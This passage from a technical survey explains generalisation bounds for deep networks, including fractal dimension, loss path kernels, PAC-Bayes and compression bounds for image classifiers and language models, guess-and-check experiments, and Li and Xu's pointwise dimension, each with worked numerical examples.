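Most of the correlations for the dimensions are positive, as the theory suggests. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, even though the experimenter sets it before training, predicts the ranking better than either dimension. The learning rate also determines how far the weights move at each step, so it can affect the dimension and the gap separately and make them appear related.

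Tan and colleagues therefore fixed the batch size and controlled statistically for the learning rate. For the five-layer network on MNIST, the correlation between Euclidean dimension and the generalisation gap was no longer significant at five of the six batch sizes. For the two networks on house prices, the loss-based dimension had a significant negative correlation with the gap in seven of twelve cases, so a higher dimension went with better generalisation. The results were more favourable for the seven-layer network on MNIST, where the loss-based dimension had a significant positive correlation with the gap at every batch size.

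In a second test, Tan and colleagues deliberately produced networks that generalised badly. They trained a network on random labels until it fitted them, then trained it on the true labels from those weights. This network had a larger generalisation gap than one that started from random weights. On AlexNet, both dimensions were higher for the badly generalising networks, as they should be, but they were lower on a five-layer convolutional network with CIFAR-10 and on the five-layer network with MNIST. Neither dimension followed the gap when the width of a convolutional network varied on CIFAR-100.

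These failures are consistent with the theorems, because the information term may dominate the bound. Tan and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and the random-label calculation above shows how large the term can be. Their experiments covered only plain stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rates and no regularisation, but they show that a low fractal dimension is not reliable evidence that a network will generalise.

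### Loss path kernels

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, summarise the path with a kernel. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss path kernel of two examples is

K(z, z′) = ∫ ⟨∇ℓ(w(t), z), ∇ℓ(w(t), z′)⟩ dt,

with the integral from the start of training to its end at time T. It is large if the changes in the weights that reduce the loss on z also tend to reduce the loss on z′.

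Gradient flow moves the weights against the average gradient of the training examples. The loss on any example z therefore falls at a rate equal to the average of ⟨∇ℓ(w, z), ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ)⟩ over the n training examples. Adding up this fall over the whole run gives the exact formula

ℓ(w(T), z) = ℓ(w(0), z) − (1/n) Σ K(z, zᵢ).

The final loss function is the initial loss plus a weighted sum of kernel functions, as in the kernel methods described earlier. This kernel depends on the path, so it can reflect features that the network learns during training, whereas the neural tangent kernel uses only gradients at the initial weights.

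The standard complexity bound for a kernel ball depends on the norm of the function and the kernel's values K(zᵢ, zᵢ). For this kernel, the squared norm equals the total fall in training loss, D. Let G be the integral of ‖∇ℓ(w(t), zᵢ)‖² over the run, averaged over the training examples. The main term of the bound is then

Γ = 2√(D·G/n).

For example, if the training loss falls by 0.7 and G = 100, Γ is 0.26 with 4,000 training examples. Fast convergence keeps Γ small because the gradients shrink before much can accumulate.

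The kernel depends on the sample, so a bound for a fixed kernel is not enough. Chen and colleagues use stability to show that different samples usually produce similar kernels. For convex losses, replacing one training example changes the final weights by at most 2LT/n, where L bounds the size of the gradients. For non-convex losses, their bound on this change grows exponentially with T. The difference between kernels adds a term ε to the generalization bound, along with a confidence term of order √(ln n/n).

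For non-convex losses, ε is at most of order e^(T/2)/n^(3/4) or √(T/n), whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. As n grows, ε falls faster than 1/√n if T stays fixed, but may not fall if T grows in proportion to n.

In one feature-learning problem, the kernel approach gives a small Γ with far fewer examples than fixed-kernel methods need. The label depends, through a polynomial of degree p, on the projection of d normally distributed inputs onto one unknown direction. For a two-stage training procedure from earlier work, Γ becomes small with about d^(s/2 + 2) examples, where s is the lowest nonzero degree in the polynomial's Hermite expansion. Fixed-kernel methods need about d^p. With d = 100, s = 2 and p = 6, this is a million examples instead of a trillion.

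The theory is less informative for very wide networks that stay close to the neural tangent kernel. Chen and colleagues bound Γ from above using the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. With labels of +1 and −1 and an initial output of zero, this bound is at least 1.4 at the end of a long training run, even with unlimited data.

Chen and colleagues measured Γ for a network with 400 hidden units trained to distinguish 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. Γ rose with the generalisation gap and then levelled off. For the same trained network, the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky was 12,557.3, far larger than Γ. When they replaced some of the labels with random ones, both the gap and Γ increased with the share of random labels. Noisy labels keep the gradients large for longer, which makes G larger. Unlike whole-class measures, Γ therefore takes different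 values for true and random labels on the same images.

Γ also followed the gap for ResNet-18 trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set with stochastic gradient descent. Chen and colleagues suggest using Γ to decide when to stop training without a test set. But the theorem for stochastic gradient descent has another term of order T/√n, up to constants and logarithms, where T is the number of batches. Ignoring those factors, the term reaches 1 after 224 batches with 50,000 images, which is less than one pass through the data at 128 images per batch. The full bound therefore does not guarantee that the trained network generalises.

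## Bounds from prior probability and compression

The bound by Dupuis and colleagues adds a penalty for how improbable the training path was under a distribution chosen before seeing the data. The original form of this idea instead penalizes how improbable the final network, or its neighbourhood, was before training. It gave the first error guarantees better than guessing for networks with far more weights than training examples, and researchers have since extended it to language models with billions of parameters. But almost all of these guarantees apply to a modified version of the trained network.

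### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A union bound over K hypotheses allows each one the same failure probability, δ/K. We can instead allow hypothesis h a failure probability of δP(h), where we choose the numbers P(h) before seeing the data and they add up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

L(h) ≤ Lₙ(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The distribution P is the prior. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.029 for a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million, and 0.59 for one with a prior probability of 2^(−10,000). The bound is valid for any prior that does not depend on the training sample, but a poor prior makes it loose.

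Under a continuous prior over weights, every exact setting has probability zero, so this bound is useless. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the single network with a distribution Q over weights, the posterior, which may depend on the training sample in any way. The resulting classifier is random, because it draws new weights from Q for each prediction. Its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

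KL(Q‖P) = E ln(q(w)/p(w)),

where q and p are the densities of Q and P, and the average is over weights w drawn from Q. If Q is the prior restricted to a region of prior probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). A large region of good networks therefore has a smaller penalty than a small one.

McAllester proved the first theorem of this kind in the late 1990s, and Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a sharper version by Langford and Seeger. Let L(Q) and Lₙ(Q) be the expected error and the training error, averaged over networks drawn from Q. For any prior chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

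kl(Lₙ(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Here kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart the error rates a and b are. Because it is at least 2(a − b)², we also get a simpler but looser bound with a square root, like the one above.

A short proof gives almost the same inequality.

1. For one fixed network h, the average of e^(n·kl(Lₙ(h)‖L(h))) over training samples is at most n + 1.
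2. The same limit holds after averaging over networks drawn from the prior. By Markov's inequality, the prior average is at most (n + 1)/δ on all but a fraction δ of samples.
3. For any function g of the weights, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P. Taking g = n·kl(Lₙ(h)‖L(h)) bounds the average of kl under Q.
4. Since kl is convex, its value at the average error rates is no larger than its average value.

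The posterior Q appears only in the third step, after the sample has satisfied the bound in the second step, so Q can depend on the data.

### The 2017 bound for MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy applied the theorem to a network with one hidden layer of 600 ReLU units and about 471,000 parameters. They trained it on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The trained network had a test error of 1.8%.

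Their prior was a normal distribution centred on the random initial weights, with the same variance λ for every weight. Their posterior was also normal, with its own mean wᵢ and variance sᵢ for each weight. If wᵢ⁰ is the initial value, the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ [sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) + (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²/λ].

A weight adds nothing to the penalty if its mean stays at the initial value and its variance stays at λ. Reducing the variance to a hundredth of λ adds 1.8, even if the mean does not move. The penalty is therefore small when training moves the weights only slightly and most of them can vary widely without causing errors.

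Starting from the trained network, Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to minimise a version of the bound itself. The resulting posterior had a training error of 2.8% and a divergence of 5,144, or about 0.011 per parameter. With δ = 0.025, the right side of the theorem is

(5,144 + ln(55,000/0.025)) / 54,999 = 0.094.

The largest error rate b for which kl(0.028‖b) is at most 0.094 is 0.161. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 16.1% for the random network. The looser square-root version would give 24.5%. (Dziugaite and Roy also paid a small penalty for choosing λ after training, which does not change these figures.)

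The random network's measured test error was 3.4%, about a fifth of the bound. For six architectures with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, so the penalty distinguishes true labels from random ones.

The guarantee covers a random network drawn from the posterior, not the one that stochastic gradient descent found. The original weights lie well inside the region that the posterior covers, but a low average error over that region does not guarantee a low error at those weights.

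### Short descriptions

Compression gives another way to choose a prior. Suppose a code describes each network by a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If the string for h has ℓ(h) bits, the numbers 2^(−ℓ(h)) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is then ℓ(h)·ln 2. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to one kilobyte has a margin of 0.24, and one that compresses to ten kilobytes has a margin of 0.74. The smallest CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels has 1.2 million weights, which take up almost five megabytes at 32 bits each.

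Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, made this argument without a prior over the original networks. Suppose a compressed network has q parameters, each with r possible values, and its outputs on the training inputs stay within γ of the original network's outputs. Then, with high probability, the compressed network's error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples that the original network classifies with margin at most γ, plus a term of order √(q·ln r/n).

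They illustrate this with a linear classifier whose weight vector c has length 1 and whose margin is γ on inputs of length 1. With probability 8cᵢ²/γ², the compression replaces coordinate cᵢ with γ²/(8cᵢ), and otherwise it sets the coordinate to zero. The expected value of each new coordinate is cᵢ, and the number of nonzero coordinates is about 8/γ². With γ = 0.2 that is 200, whether the original vector had a thousand coordinates or a million. The output for any fixed input changes by more than γ with probability at most 1/8.

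For deep networks, the compression method of Arora and colleagues depends on how layers respond to noise. A matrix can stretch the signal from a real image much more than it stretches random noise. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, and its input is a signal in the top singular direction plus random noise with 100 times the signal's squared length. In the output, the noise has only about twice the signal's squared length. Arora and colleagues injected noise into the layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and found that it shrank rapidly relative to the signal in later layers. Compression errors behave like such noise, so they change the network's output less than the product of spectral norms suggests.

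The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than earlier norm-based bounds, but they apply only to the compressed network. Arora and colleagues pointed out that a bound for the original network would need a separate argument, for example that the properties they measured on training inputs also hold on all other inputs.

### Numerical bounds for image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) combined PAC-Bayes with standard methods for compressing a trained network. The resulting bound guarantees a top-choice error rate of at most 96.5% on ImageNet, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The paper estimates that, for a sharp bound, a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have to compress to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size achieved. By the theorem above, its guaranteed error rate would then be about 32%.

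In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtained shorter descriptions by restricting training. They set the weights to θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ contains the initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a short vector that is the only part changed by training. They also round each entry of w to one of a few learned values and use shorter codes for the more common values. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the description needs only w and the list of values.

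Suppose w has 5,000 entries, each taking one of seven possible values and encoded in 2.5 bits on average. The description is about 12,700 bits long, and the margin for 50,000 images is 0.30. A longer w would fit the training data better but increase the margin, so Lotfi and colleagues searched for the length that gave the lowest sum of training error and margin.

The table compares their bounds on the error rate with those from 2018.

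| Data | 2018 bound | 2022 bound | 2022 bound, prior fitted to some of the data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.6% | 32.8% | 10.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

The bounds in the fourth column are misleadingly good. They come from training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on it, and computing the bound from the remaining examples. This is valid, but the prior network already generalises well. Lotfi and colleagues showed that applying Hoeffding's inequality to such a network on the remaining examples gave bounds as good as or better than earlier PAC-Bayes bounds of this type. This kind of bound works like an ordinary hold-out test and does not explain why training on the first part of the data succeeded.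 The third column is more informative because its prior does not depend on the data.

Those bounds cover the compressed network, which is the one Lotfi and colleagues trained, but not a network trained in the usual way with all its weights free. Shuffling the pixels or the labels made the networks harder to compress, so the bounds reflect structure in the data.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or character) from the preceding text. Its usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, so the theorems above do not apply directly. The standard solution is to smooth the model by mixing its predictions with a uniform distribution. If the uniform part has weight α and the vocabulary has V tokens, the loss cannot exceed ln(V/α).

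The tokens in a document are also not independent, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treats whole documents, or chunks of 1,024 tokens, as the examples. It compresses a GPT-2 model trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using SubLoRA, which restricts low-rank corrections to a random subspace. For chunks, the bound on the loss is 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and the bound on the error rate for the most likely next token is 96.17%. Both bounds apply only to the compressed model. Without compression, the loss bound is a vacuous 65.37 bits. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that document-level bounds require compression by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades the model's performance.

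They instead use a token-level guarantee that Lotfi's group introduced in 2024. For each position in the training text, it compares the loss on the actual next token with the expected loss on a token redrawn given the same preceding text. Every token counts as an example, so the sample is much larger. But the guarantee covers new continuations of the training text, not new documents.

Let C be the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), plus a negligible confidence term. Finzi and colleagues bound the expected token-level loss by the original model's training loss plus

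C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from storing the weights with fewer bits. The earlier token-level bound had a main term of order √C·ln V, which is much larger when C is small.

Models that make the best use of a fixed computing budget have about 20 training tokens per parameter. Storing each parameter in three bits then gives a C of about 0.1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Finzi and colleagues estimate a margin of about 1.8 nats. The training loss is typically about 2 nats, so the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for guessing.

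They then evaluated the bound at four bits per parameter on the Pythia models, which start at 70 million parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model did not quantise properly, so the largest model left had 6.9 billion parameters. The bound fell as the models grew, because the training loss, the variation in loss and the quantisation gap all fell. The two largest parts of the margin, C·ln V and √(2C), stayed the same because the number of bits per training token was constant. The guarantee applies to the quantised and smoothed model.

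*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence on the number of parameters. It describes how to train a second model, the student, guided by a teacher that trains on real text, instead of describing the final weights.

1. The student generates many candidate batches of text from its current predictions and a shared random seed.
2. The teacher selects one candidate, using a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample from the teacher's own distribution.
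3. The description records only the number of that candidate. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, where the divergence is between their distributions over batches.
4. The student trains on the selected batch, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the initial student, the seed and the recorded numbers can reproduce the final student. A step takes few bits to record when the student and teacher nearly agree, regardless of how many weights they have or how unpredictable the text is.

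Finding the right candidate would take roughly 2^KL attempts per batch, which is usually impractical. Qiu and colleagues therefore draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. This is enough for the bound, which only requires that a short description exist.

They tested character-level models on OpenWebText with 96 symbols, where random guessing gives a loss of 4.56 nats. With two billion training characters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. At 20 characters per parameter, the margin for the largest model was 0.26 nats. By the formula above, storing its weights in four bits each would give a margin of at least 1.16 nats, even with no loss in quality. The bound also improved with size for models of up to a billion parameters trained on FineWeb, a larger collection of web text.

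These are the strongest bounds for language models of this size, but they cover the smoothed student, not the teacher, and they are token-level guarantees. Repeating the data also weakens them. When Qiu and colleagues trained on the same 100 million tokens many times, the bound was lowest after about one pass. After that, the description length grew faster than the training loss fell.

Other recent work applies the same approach after pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change from the pretrained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to language models that evaluate other models' answers.

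### Returning to the original network

*Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) uses local Rademacher complexity to extend a compression bound to the original network. Let f be the trained network and g its compressed version. The generalisation gap of f is the gap of g plus the difference between the two gaps. A standard Rademacher bound for the small class of compressed networks controls the gap of g.

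The difference between the generalisation gaps of f and g is the generalisation gap of one function, the loss of f minus the loss of g. If the two networks make similar predictions, this function has a small variance, so Talagrand's inequality gives a small bound on the difference. The 2005 theory relies on the same property when it subtracts the loss of the best function f*.

Compression shows only that f and g are close on the training inputs, so they might still disagree elsewhere. Let r̂ be the root-mean-square distance between their outputs on the training inputs, and let r* be the critical radius for the set of all differences between a possible trained network and a possible compressed one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mean squared distance on new inputs is at most 2(r̂² + r*²). They can therefore restrict the Rademacher complexity to differences that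 satisfy this bound.

When the local terms are small, the gap of f is at most of order

(complexity of the compressed class) + r̂/√n + 1/√n.

Earlier compression bounds included r̂ itself. With r̂ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.001, compared with 0.1 in those bounds. The smaller term allows more aggressive compression, so the bound for the original network can have a better rate than earlier bounds for the compressed network.

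But the theorem requires a set of possible trained networks that is chosen in advance and has small local complexity. If networks in that set can produce any outputs on the training inputs, the critical radius stays constant, as in the earlier calculation for the full class. Suzuki and colleagues therefore assume that the singular values of every weight matrix fall at least as fast as j^(−α) for some α > 1/2, and they observed this decay in trained networks. The main term then grows with the number of units instead of the number of weights, apart from factors that depend on depth and norms. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units has 10,000 units and about 10 million weights. The theorem has unspecified constants, so it gives a rate but not a numerical guarantee.

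*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) presents another framework that extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network. Li and Xu's bounds, covered in the next section, also apply to the original network and use the prior probability of a ball around it.

### Optimiser or parameterisation

These bounds show that trained networks have short descriptions or lie in large regions of good networks, but they do not show why. One possible reason is that gradient descent is biased towards simple functions among the many that fit the data. Another, called the volume hypothesis, is that most weight settings that fit the data give simple functions, so almost any training method would find one. This hypothesis predicts that random weights that fit the training data will usually generalise well.

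Guess and check tests this prediction directly. It draws weights from a fixed prior until a draw fits the training set. Let p be the prior probability of a perfect fit. The result is a sample from the prior restricted to perfect fits, so its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/p). Its training error is zero, and the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds its expected error rate by

1 − exp(−(ln(1/p) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)).

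For p = e^(−500), n = 10,000 and δ = 0.025, the bound is 5%. However, guess and check would need e^500 draws on average, or about 10^217. The method can therefore be impossible to run even when its bound is small, which limits experiments to very small problems. With random binary labels, the probabilities of all 2ⁿ labellings add up to 1, so p is typically no more than about 2^(−n). The bound is then about one half or worse, which is appropriate because random labels can't be predicted better than chance.

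In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. If so, gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find a typical solution. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), Peleg and Hein later identified confounding factors in those experiments. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, gradient descent generalised better than guess and check, and only gradient descent improved with width.

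In 2021, Mingard and colleagues compared how often stochastic gradient descent found a particular function with the estimated probability that random weights fitting the data would produce it. The two were strongly correlated, and the most probable functions tended to be simple and have low error. This supports the volume hypothesis, but the probabilities for random weights were Gaussian process approximations, because direct sampling was not feasible.

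Alexander and colleagues proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a learner must recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. The learner represents its estimate as a product of d weight matrices,

W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁,

possibly with a nonlinear function between them. The number of matrices d is the depth, and their inner dimension k is the width. The width is large enough to allow any rank, so many matrices W fit the measurements, and the learner generalises only if it finds one close to the true matrix.

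Their first theorem shows that guess and check fails as width increases. As k grows, the probability that it generalises well approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the data. For normally distributed weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k. The reason is clearest when W is the product of two matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Each entry of W is then a sum of k random products, and when k is large the entries behave like independent normal variables. Measuring some directions of such a matrix gives no information about the others, so fitting the measurements does not improve generalisation.

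An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent succeeds in the same setting for two matrices of any width, provided that the measurements are informative enough and the initial weights have variance at most of order k^(−13.5). Guess and check uses a prior with much larger weights, so part of gradient descent's advantage may come from its small initial weights.

Depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem applies to a true matrix of rank one and a product of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them, scaled to have norm 1. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than any other, so it is close to rank one, and the parameterisation alone favours simple solutions in this case. Random weights that fit the measurements then give nearly the right matrix, except with probability at most of order 1/d.

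Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. The performance of guess and check fell to chance as width increased and approached that of gradient descent as depth increased. Alexander and colleagues saw the same trends with Leaky ReLU, which their theorems do not cover, although gradient descent generalised less well with it than with the other activation functions.

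The theorems use different priors, since only the second rescales the product. The first also sets how closely guess and check must fit the measurements before letting the width grow, and a stricter requirement might change the result. Neither theorem covers ordinary ReLU networks. Alexander and colleagues tried to include ReLU in the experiments, but even for these small matrices, guess and check needed too many draws to find a fit.

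## Complexity assigned to a single trained network

The bounds based on prior probability give each hypothesis its own penalty, but most of them cover a random or compressed network instead of the one that training produced. A pointwise complexity d(h) is a value for one particular hypothesis. The aim is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

L(h) ≤ Lₙ(h) + C√((d(h) + ln(1/δ))/n)

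for some constant C. Such a bound can be small for a network that generalises even if the class also contains networks that memorise. In 2026 Li and Xu derived a value of d(h) for deep networks from the features that the trained network computes. Their proof builds on a simpler and more general version of the 2005 localisation argument.

### Uniform localized convergence

Theorem 3.3 of the 2005 paper uses the same fixed point r* for every function and requires the variance condition and a sub-root function ψ. In *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, Xu and Zeevi (2020) removed both requirements and gave each function its own correction, a result they call uniform localized convergence.

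Let T(f) be any measure of the size of f with values between 0 and R, such as Pf². Suppose that for each fixed radius r, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap Pf − Pₙf is at most ψ(r; δ) for every f with T(f) ≤ r. The function ψ only has to be non-decreasing in r. Then for any smallest radius r₀, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f with T(f) > r₀ satisfies

Pf − Pₙf ≤ ψ(2T(f); δ/log₂(2R/r₀)).

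The proof applies the assumption at the radii 2r₀, 4r₀, 8r₀ and so on up to R, and divides the failure probability among them. The smallest of these radii that is at least T(f) is at most 2T(f), so ψ(2T(f)) bounds the gap of f. With R = 1 and r₀ = 10⁻⁸, 27 radii are enough. Dividing the failure probability among them raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to about 6.3 at 95% confidence.

For a linear model, where ψ(r) = √(dr/n), the new bound has the same order as the old one. It improves on the old one for richer classes, where ψ often grows more slowly than √r. For losses between −1 and 1, the 2005 theory bounds the excess risk of the empirical minimiser by about √(L*·r*) when the lowest risk, L*, is larger than r*. Xu and Zeevi reduce this to about ψ(L*). They also replace L* with a smaller quantity, the lowest risk after subtracting from each example's loss the lowest loss that any hypothesis achieves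 on that example.

Suppose ψ(r) = √(√r/n) and L* = 0.1. With n = 10,000 examples, r* is 0.0022, the old expression is 0.015 and the new one is 0.0056. With a million examples, the old expression is 0.0032 and the new one is 0.00056. The old expression shrinks as n^(−1/3) and the new one as n^(−1/2).

Xu and Zeevi also wanted a bound that depends on V*, the variance of the best hypothesis's loss, which can be much smaller than L*. Empirical risk minimisation cannot always achieve this. In one earlier example, V* is zero and a rate of log n/n is possible, but the minimiser's excess risk falls more slowly than 1/√n. Their alternative uses half of the data to estimate the lowest risk. On the other half, it minimises the training loss plus a penalty, which is ψ applied to a multiple of the average squared difference between the hypothesis's loss and that estimate. The resulting excess risk is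 of order ψ(V*) or r*, whichever is larger.

If T measures loss or variance, none of this helps with a network that can fit any labels. As in the 2005 theory, a small radius does not exclude networks that memorise the sample, so ψ(r) is at least about r. The bound on a network's generalisation gap is therefore at least about twice its expected error.

The theorem allows other choices of T, and Li and Xu identify the property a pointwise complexity needs. For every subset of the class chosen in advance, the largest complexity in the subset must bound the largest gap, and each function's complexity must not depend on the subset. Ordinary Rademacher complexity is unsuitable because it is defined for a set of functions rather than for each function.

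### Pointwise dimension

Li and Xu use the prior probability of a neighbourhood. Let π be a prior over hypotheses chosen before seeing the data, and let B(f, ε) be the ball of hypotheses within distance ε of f. The pointwise dimension of f at radius ε is

ln(1/π(B(f, ε))).

The natural distance between two hypotheses is the difference between their generalisation gaps. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f then satisfies

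L(f) − Lₙ(f) ≤ (5/4)·min over ε of {ε + √((ln(1/π(B(f, ε))) + ln(M/δ))/(2n))},

where M is about log₂(4√n). Li and Xu call this the one-shot bound because it uses a single radius.

The proof uses the prior restricted to the ball as the PAC-Bayes posterior. This posterior's divergence from the prior equals the pointwise dimension, so the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average gap over the ball. Every hypothesis in the ball has a gap within ε of f's, so f's gap is at most ε above the average. The result applies to the trained network itself, without added noise or compression.

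Suppose π(B(f, ε)) = ε¹⁰⁰, as for a point in a 100-dimensional space. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence.

| Radius ε | Pointwise dimension | Square-root term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 0.109 | 0.261 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 0.123 | 0.217 |
| 0.02 | 391 | 0.141 | 0.201 |
| 0.01 | 461 | 0.153 | 0.203 |
| 0.001 | 691 | 0.187 | 0.234 |

The best radius is about 0.02. A description-length bound corresponds to radius zero, where the pointwise dimension here is infinite. Fractal dimension also describes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, and it would be 100 in this example. Li and Xu argue that generalisation depends on the geometry at a finite radius, where a network with millions of weights may have far fewer directions that matter. This would be consistent with the weak evidence for fractal measures. Tan and colleagues found that the correlation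 between these measures and the generalisation gap was partly due to training settings.

A second theorem adds up contributions from many radii. If the pointwise dimension grows as 1/ε², the resulting bound is of order 1/√n up to logarithms, whereas the one-shot bound is of order n^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1.

The distance in the one-shot bound depends on the unknown gaps, so for networks Li and Xu replace it with a larger distance, based on the mean squared difference between two hypotheses' losses on the training sample and on new data. They also limit how loose the original version can be by proving that, for any prior and sample, the largest value of the expression in braces, without the confidence term, is at most twice the largest absolute gap in the class. But a large value for one network does not show that it generalises badly, because a hypothesis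 with no gap can still have positive complexity.

### Shrinking the dimension instead of the radius

Li and Xu claim that classical localisation shrinks a radius, while their version shrinks the dimension. In the linear example, each round of localisation reduces the radius r but leaves the dimension d unchanged, so every function in the class has the same d. A pointwise dimension, by contrast, can be 100 for one network and a million for another in the same class.

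In a kernel method, the number of eigenvalues above the radius already acts as a dimension, and it falls as the radius grows. But the kernel is fixed, so every function in the class has the same eigenvalues. The new step in Li and Xu's work is to take the eigenvalues from the trained network's features, so they can differ between a network that generalises and one that memorises.

Estimating a pointwise dimension of d by drawing random networks would take about e^d draws, which is impractical for the same reason that guess and check is. Li and Xu therefore calculate an upper bound on the dimension from the network's structure.

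### From features to Riemannian Dimension

In a fully connected network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, the feature matrix Fₗ has one column for each training example and one row for each unit in layer l, and F₀ contains the inputs. To bound the prior probability of a ball, we need to know how far the weights can move before the outputs change by more than ε.

The neural tangent kernel answers this with a linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. Li and Xu use an exact identity instead. For two weight matrices with no activation function,

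W₂′W₁′ − W₂W₁ = W₂′(W₁′ − W₁) + (W₂′ − W₂)W₁.

Suppose each matrix is a single number, and W₁ changes from 2 to 2.5 while W₂ changes from 3 to 4. The product increases by 4, from 6 to 10. The two terms on the right are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 1 × 2 = 2, which add up to exactly 4, while the linear approximation gives 3.5.

The same telescoping expansion works for any number of layers with activation functions between them. It replaces one weight matrix at a time, and each term involves the trained network's features from the layer before. Let Mₗ be the largest factor by which the layers after layer l can magnify a change in its output. If the activation functions never magnify differences, as with ReLU, the total squared change in the outputs is at most

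L·Σ Mₗ²·‖(Wₗ′ − Wₗ)Fₗ₋₁‖².

A change to Wₗ therefore does not affect the training outputs if it acts only in directions that the features Fₗ₋₁ do not occupy.

The feature Gram matrix Fₗ₋₁Fₗ₋₁ᵀ shows which directions the features occupy. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the total squared size of the training features along it. Multiplying this matrix by L·Mₗ² gives a matrix Aₗ that includes the effect of the later layers. If R bounds the size of the weights, the effective rank of Aₗ is the number of eigenvalues λ with

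λR² ≥ nε²/2.

Changes to the weights in the other directions hardly affect the outputs at radius ε. The effective dimension also takes account of how far each eigenvalue is above the threshold:

d_eff(Aₗ) = ½ Σ ln(8R²λₖ/(nε²)),

with the sum over the directions that the effective rank counts.

Suppose a layer receives six features, R = 1, and the eigenvalues divided by n are 1, 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

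| Radius ε | Smallest λ/n that counts | Effective rank | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 6 | 21.2 |

The remaining difficulty is that the prior must be fixed before training, but the important directions are known only afterward. Li and Xu build a prior in which these directions are random. Each layer is sampled by drawing a rank r, then an r-dimensional subspace of the layer's inputs, and finally weights that respond only to that subspace. For a layer with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and r = 3, specifying the subspace takes 3 × 97 = 291 numbers and specifying the weights within it takes 3 × 50 = 150, for a total of 441, compared with 5,000 weights in the full layer.

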